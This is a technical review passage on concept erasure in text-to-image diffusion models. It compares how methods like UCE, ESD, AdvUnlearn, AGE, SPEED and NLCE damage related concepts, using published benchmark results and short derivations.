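Early tests could hardly detect such side effects. According to *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026), they often used a few direct prompts for the erased concept and coarse quality scores on generic prompts. Newer studies erase a concept and then prompt the generator for the most closely related concepts. Most of the methods they test edit the generator, so their results provide little evidence about edits to the text encoder. The main exception is AdvUnlearn, which retrains the encoder in its standard form.

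### Close relatives

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, built a benchmark called EraseBench from more than 100 concepts. Each target has neighbours of one of four kinds: objects that look alike (cat and lynx), painters with similar styles (Monet and Pissarro), members of the same family (goldfish and guppy), and things that people name together (lock and key). A language model proposed many of the neighbours, and people discarded concepts that image models couldn't draw well. (The list still gives "violin" as a relative of "emerald", presumably by mistake.)

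The researchers applied five methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They generated ten pictures for each of more than ten prompts per concept and had CLIP classify them. The table gives the share of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept in the prompt:

| Method | Part edited | Erased objects | Similar objects | Similar painters | Things named together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
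| UCE | generator | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | generator | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | generator | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| Receler | generator | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | encoder | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |

UCE did the least harm to related concepts, but the object it was meant to erase still appeared in more than 40% of the pictures. Erasure did the most damage to the styles of similar painters. After AdvUnlearn erased a painter's style, CLIP recognised similar painters' styles less than half as often as before.

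Adversarial training is at least as likely a cause of this damage as editing the encoder. AdvUnlearn, which edits the encoder, uses the same erasure objective as ESD, which edits the generator, and the two did about equally well on similar objects. AdvUnlearn did worse on painters, but it also trains against adversarial prompts. So does Receler, which adds small trained layers to the generator, and it did worse still. EraseBench doesn't include HiRM or TEA, but in a test by TEA's developers, TEA did less harm to ordinary captions than AdvUnlearn.

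The averages don't show how widely the damage varies between related concepts. After AdvUnlearn erased "cat", CLIP still recognised 99% of the tigers but only 74% of the lynxes, down from 94%. It also recognised 87% of the kittens, so the edit damaged a different species while largely failing to erase kittens. Erasing "ukulele" with the same method cut recognition of violins from 100% to 43%.

Amara and colleagues also tested two unrelated prompts, "hot air balloon" and "house", after erasing cats, goats or seals. CLIP recognised the prompted object in every picture with every method. This is somewhat reassuring, but both objects are very easy to draw, so a moderate weakening might not show.

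Editing can lower a picture's quality even when its subject is still recognisable. A model trained on people's ratings scored the images for distortions, with higher scores for cleaner ones. For the neighbours of "cat", the score fell from 87.7 to 72.4 with UCE and 74.6 with AdvUnlearn. When the target was "goat", "lock" or "goldfish", UCE's pictures scored highest among the three edited models tested, but still 6 to 10 points below the originals. Eleven people who compared pictures of neighbours before and after UCE mostly preferred the originals for quality, and nine others did the same for AdvUnlearn.

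### Categories and attributes

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested broader and narrower concepts with a benchmark called SEE. They took 79 objects from COCO in 11 categories and described each with an optional size, colour and material, with three choices for each attribute. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 prompts in all. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated four pictures per prompt, and checked the pictures with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

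Erasing "cup" with any of four generator edits cut CLIP's recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Recognition of everything outside the erased concept fell from 92.2% to 66.9% with UCE, 53.9% with ESD and 54.9% with AdvUnlearn. AdvUnlearn, the encoder edit, did about as much damage as ESD but left fewer of the erased objects (24.7% against 32.8%).

Erasing a whole category had little effect on prompts for its members. After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and similar objects still produced vehicles in 91.6% to 95.4% of pictures, compared with 95.7% before. The rate for AdvUnlearn was 93.2%. Kitchen objects were easier to suppress, but they still appeared in 58.9% to 66.1% of pictures.

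Saha and colleagues count the surviving cars as failures, which is fair if the developer wanted to remove all vehicles. If the target had been "garbage truck", the same cars would count as well preserved. The target word alone doesn't show which related concepts the developer wants to remove.

SEE also includes prompts with two objects, one of which has been erased, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". In one example, the bench disappeared and the bird came out wooden. The unedited model put the attribute on the wrong object in 35.0% of its pictures. After the edits, the rate rose to 52.1% with UCE, 60.0% with AdvUnlearn, and 61.1% with SPM, which adds a small adapter to the generator.

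In the bench example, attention maps show that the attention for "wooden" moves from the bench to the bird. A CLIP embedding can't include information from later words, so the embedding of "wooden", which comes before "bench", can't record which object it describes. If the later embeddings no longer represent a bench, the generator may apply "wooden" to one of the remaining objects.

### How far the damage spreads

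In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) measured how erasing one concept damages another. Their NetFive collection has five groups of five concepts from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. One group contains the English springer and four other dogs, and the others contain vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment. They fine-tuned the generator to treat one concept like an empty prompt, generated 500 pictures of every concept, and counted how often the correct label was among a classifier's top five guesses.

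Erasing the English springer removed it completely and clearly damaged the other four dogs, but left nearly everything outside the group unchanged. The exceptions were "oboe" and "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells). The unedited model drew these correctly only about 60% of the time, and almost any edit made them worse, including edits targeting Taylor Swift and nudity. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the concepts that were this easily damaged were "bell cote" and "projector".

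Some tests also show damage to unrelated prompts. The losses of 25 points or more in SEE are mostly on unrelated objects, since the objects to be preserved when "cup" is erased range from bicycles to toothbrushes. Zhang and colleagues used ten objects with little in common in their test of double projections, and ESD still lowered accuracy on the nine it should have preserved by 19.5 points. UCE lowered it by 6.7 points, far less than in SEE.

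Part of the gap may come from the attributes in SEE's prompts. After "blue couch" was erased, the edited models could no longer produce a blue chair. But erasing "large bed" also spoiled images of a red clock, though the two prompts share no word. The unedited model did well on SEE's prompts, which is evidence against the explanation that they were fragile to begin with. Because the disagreement remains unexplained, it is safer to say that damage is usually greatest on related prompts than that it is limited to them.

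### Overlapping directions

The simplest cause of leakage is that related concepts share parts of their embeddings. Part of the embedding for "blue couch" represents "blue" and part represents furniture, so removing the whole direction also weakens both in a prompt for a blue chair. SEE's results fit this explanation, because concepts whose CLIP embeddings were more similar to the target's lost more accuracy. The results cover both encoder and generator edits, but only one of the six methods edits the encoder.

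Overlap can't fully explain the damage. The cosine between two concepts is the same in both directions, yet Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept could harm another much more than the reverse. The fragile oboe suggests that a small loss may ruin a concept that the generator barely manages, while a related concept that it handles well survives the same loss.

### Features that early layers share

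An edit can also act before the encoder has separated related concepts. In the Diffusion Lens study, T5 represented an unfamiliar animal as a mammal before it represented the right species. If a developer tried to erase the dik-dik by scrambling its representation at the mammal stage, the edit would also disturb features that the encoder uses for deer and goats, even if the final embeddings of the three animals are easy to separate.

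The layer test in the HiRM study suggests that this happens in practice, since losses aimed at CLIP's first layers did the most damage to ordinary captions. However, the test concerned nudity and measured damage to captions in general rather than to closely related concepts.

### Traces of other words

A third source of leakage is context. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Pinpoint Eraser for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Residual Attention Gate*, give the example of erasing Bill Clinton while keeping Bill Murray. The problem is especially severe in CLIP, where "a photo of Bill Clinton" and "a photo of Bill Murray" have the same embedding at "Bill" because the causal mask hides the surname. An edit to that embedding for one man therefore also affects the other. Only the embeddings of later tokens differ between the two prompts, which is why Lee and colleagues make their edit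 depend on the relations between tokens.

Self-attention also carries information in the other direction, from an erased word into words that should stay. In the prompt for a black baseball hat, the embedding of "hat" contains some information about "baseball", so removing that information from every embedding would alter the hat.

Double projections show that such traces matter even when an edit is orthogonal by design. Zhang and colleagues choose a change $\Delta W$ that has no effect on the vector $c$ of a preserved concept. The generator, however, receives a vector $z$ that also depends on position, which they write as $z = c + q$. The effect of the edit is then

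$$\Delta W z = \Delta W c + \Delta W q = \Delta W q$$

which is zero only if $q$ also happens to be safe. In the earlier example in three dimensions, the edit left the neighbour $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ unchanged. If context moves it to $(0.6, 0.9, 0)$, the same edit gives $(0.675, 0.9, 0)$. The sum is a simplification, since CLIP adds position vectors before its twelve layers rather than after them, and Zhang and colleagues say that self-attention makes the problem worse.

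Double projections did less damage in Flux, where Zhang and colleagues edited the embedding layers before any mixing. UCE's average drop for preserved objects was also smaller, at 2.2 points in Flux compared with 6.7 in the older model, which would be expected if both methods suffer from the same interference. But UCE left 23.9% of the erased objects recognisable in Flux, compared with 7.8% in the older model, so the smaller drop may simply reflect a weaker edit.

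### Choosing what replaces the concept

Many methods map the erased concept to an empty prompt. Amara and colleagues did this in EraseBench for every method that needed an anchor. Bui and colleagues compared the empty prompt with six other replacements for the target in each group: a synonym, two close relatives, the general category, and two unrelated concepts.

Replacing a concept with a synonym did the least damage but hardly erased anything. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Close relatives worked best in all five groups, for example a Clumber spaniel in place of an English springer, or a moving van in place of a garbage truck.

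Their method, AGE (Adaptive Guided Erasure), searches for such a replacement automatically. With $\Phi_\theta$ for the original generator's prediction, $\Phi_{\theta'}$ for the edited one's, $c_e$ for the erased concept and $c_t$ for the replacement, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_t} \; \lVert \Phi_{\theta'}(c_e) - \Phi_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \Phi_{\theta'}(c_t) - \Phi_\theta(c_t) \rVert^2$$

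The search for $c_t$ raises both terms. Raising the first rules out synonyms, since the generator already produces similar images for them and the target. Raising the second finds the concept that the edit disturbs most, usually one closely related to the target. Training then lowers both terms, so the generator learns to draw the related concept in place of the target and to keep drawing the related concept as before. The replacement $c_t$ can be a blend of a few concepts.

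In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, AGE lowered the accuracy of the other nine objects by 5.6 points, against 19.5 for ESD. AGE's erasure was slightly weaker, with 9.6% of the erased objects still recognisable, compared with 7.2% for ESD. Both methods edit the generator. TEA takes much the same approach as AGE in the encoder, using clothed women in similar scenes as anchors for nudity, but Bui and colleagues' comparison of seven replacements doesn't cover encoder edits.

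Amara and colleagues were less successful when they erased Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" as the anchor, which didn't reliably protect similar painters. This doesn't contradict Bui and colleagues, because a movement is a broader category than a painter, not a close relative. Using another painter as the anchor might work better technically, but requests for one artist would then return imitations of another, who may also object.

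An easier precaution is to erase a concept together with its synonyms, such as "cat" with "kitten" and "tabby". When Amara and colleagues did this, the average distortion score for visually similar objects was 78.3, where higher means less distortion. The score was 71.9 when they erased the concept alone and 71.4 when they added unrelated targets instead of synonyms.

### Protecting a list exactly

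Null-space constraints offer the strongest protection on paper. Double projections rely on them, permitting only changes with no effect on the protected vectors, and so does the method that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) present in *SPEED*. Zhang and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 shows the potential gain:

| Method | Erased object still recognised | Average drop for the other nine |
|---|---|---|
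| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points |
| Double projections | 0.8% | 2.4 points |

Protecting other concepts does not visibly weaken erasure here, but the test is easy. A French horn and a golf ball overlap so little that protecting one hardly restricts the removal of the other.

Protecting concepts close to the target requires a larger edit. Let $s$ be the cosine between the target and the nearest vector in the protected space. The edit can use only the part of the target outside that space, which has length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ if the target has length one. To remove the target completely, the matrix $\Delta W$ must therefore be $1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times as large as without protection.

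A larger matrix does more harm elsewhere. Lee and colleagues, the group behind Concept Pinpoint Eraser, model the token embeddings $e$ of concepts to keep as clusters. Each cluster has an average $\mu_r$ and a share $\pi_r$ of the embeddings. If all clusters scatter with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the expected disturbance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta W e \rVert^2 = \sigma^2 \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2 + \sum_r \pi_r \lVert \Delta W \mu_r \rVert^2$$

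A null-space constraint can remove only the second term. The first remains, and it grows with the square of the matrix's size. Protecting a concept multiplies the first term by about 1.6 if the concept's cosine to the target is 0.6, and by about 5.3 if it is 0.9. Real embeddings aren't evenly scattered, so these factors are only a guide. Lee and colleagues use the result to argue for a gate that applies the edit only when it detects the target.

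Protecting a longer list of concepts also restricts the edit more, so SPEED shortens the list. It calculates the edit without any protection, measures how far each listed concept would move, and keeps only those that would move more than average. This is consistent with Bui and colleagues' finding that most of the damage is local, though it leaves the less affected concepts unprotected. SPEED then adds slightly altered copies of the remaining vectors, to cover prompts that don't match them exactly, and requires the start token to stay fixed.

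Li and colleagues report that SPEED can erase 100 concepts in five seconds. In the HiRM study's celebrity test, it erased nearly all its targets and kept most other people recognisable. But SPEED edits the generator, so these results don't show how well the same constraint would work on the encoder's weights.

Amara and colleagues saw that protecting related concepts can weaken erasure. When they erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other relatives to the list of preserved concepts, the relatives looked better but were still distorted. As the list grew, cats gradually came back. They show this only in example pictures.

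### Giving neighbours back what they lost

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, accept some disturbance and then try to repair it. Their method, NLCE, finds neighbours among Wikipedia titles, drops abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity to the target. With $P_F$ for a weighted projection onto the target's directions and $P_N$ for one onto the neighbours', it applies

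$$P = I - \beta P_F + \gamma\, P_N P_F$$

The middle term removes the target's directions, and the last term adds back any removed part that the neighbours share. Directions that account for more of the variation among the target's embeddings get more weight.

With the same target $(1, 0, 0)$ and neighbour $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$, plain projection leaves the neighbour with a cosine of 0.80 to its original direction. NLCE's formula raises this to 0.90, but it turns the target into $(0.36, 0.48, 0)$. This is the neighbour scaled by 0.6, so the target keeps a component of 0.36 along the concept's original direction.

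NLCE builds this operator into the generator's key and value matrices. It also weakens attention to any remaining trace of the target and deletes image features where such traces persist, so its results don't isolate the change to the text vectors. Shi and colleagues tested it on two flowers and two dog breeds. These are averages over the four targets, calculated from their published figures, with the unedited model's accuracy set to 100%:

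| Method | Target still recognised | Other flowers or breeds recognised | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 33.8 |
| MACE | 2% | 50.3% | 32.4 |
| UCE | 9% | 56.4% | 33.1 |
| AdaVD | 15% | 65.5% | 34.0 |
| RECE | 0% | 67.5% | 32.9 |
| GLoCE | 59% | 76.4% | 33.3 |
| NLCE | 7% | 80.3% | 33.5 |

RECE, which alternates edits like UCE's with attacks on the edited model, is the fairest comparison for NLCE because it removed every target. NLCE kept about 13 percentage points more of the neighbours than RECE, though even it lost about a fifth of them. It also left 12% of the camellias and 16% of the Chesapeake Bay retrievers recognisable. All the published target rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 pictures per target, so 16% would be four pictures.

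### Why average scores look healthy

The same table shows that the CLIP score reveals little about damage to neighbours. AdaVD scored slightly higher than the unedited model, although a classifier no longer recognised a third of the other flowers and breeds. With MACE, the classifier no longer recognised half of them, but the CLIP score fell by only 4%. CLIP apparently scores an image of the wrong breed almost as high as one of the right breed, because both show a dog.

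These scores probably come from prompts about flowers and dogs, because the unedited model scores about 32.5 in one collection and 35.0 in the other. COCO captions would be even less sensitive, since they describe everyday scenes and rarely name a breed. Suppose one caption in 200 mentions a neighbour of the erased concept, and the edit ruins all of those pictures, lowering their CLIP score from 0.31 to 0.19. The average over all captions then falls by 0.0006. In the HiRM study, changing the random seed alone moved the average by up to 0.005, about eight times as much.
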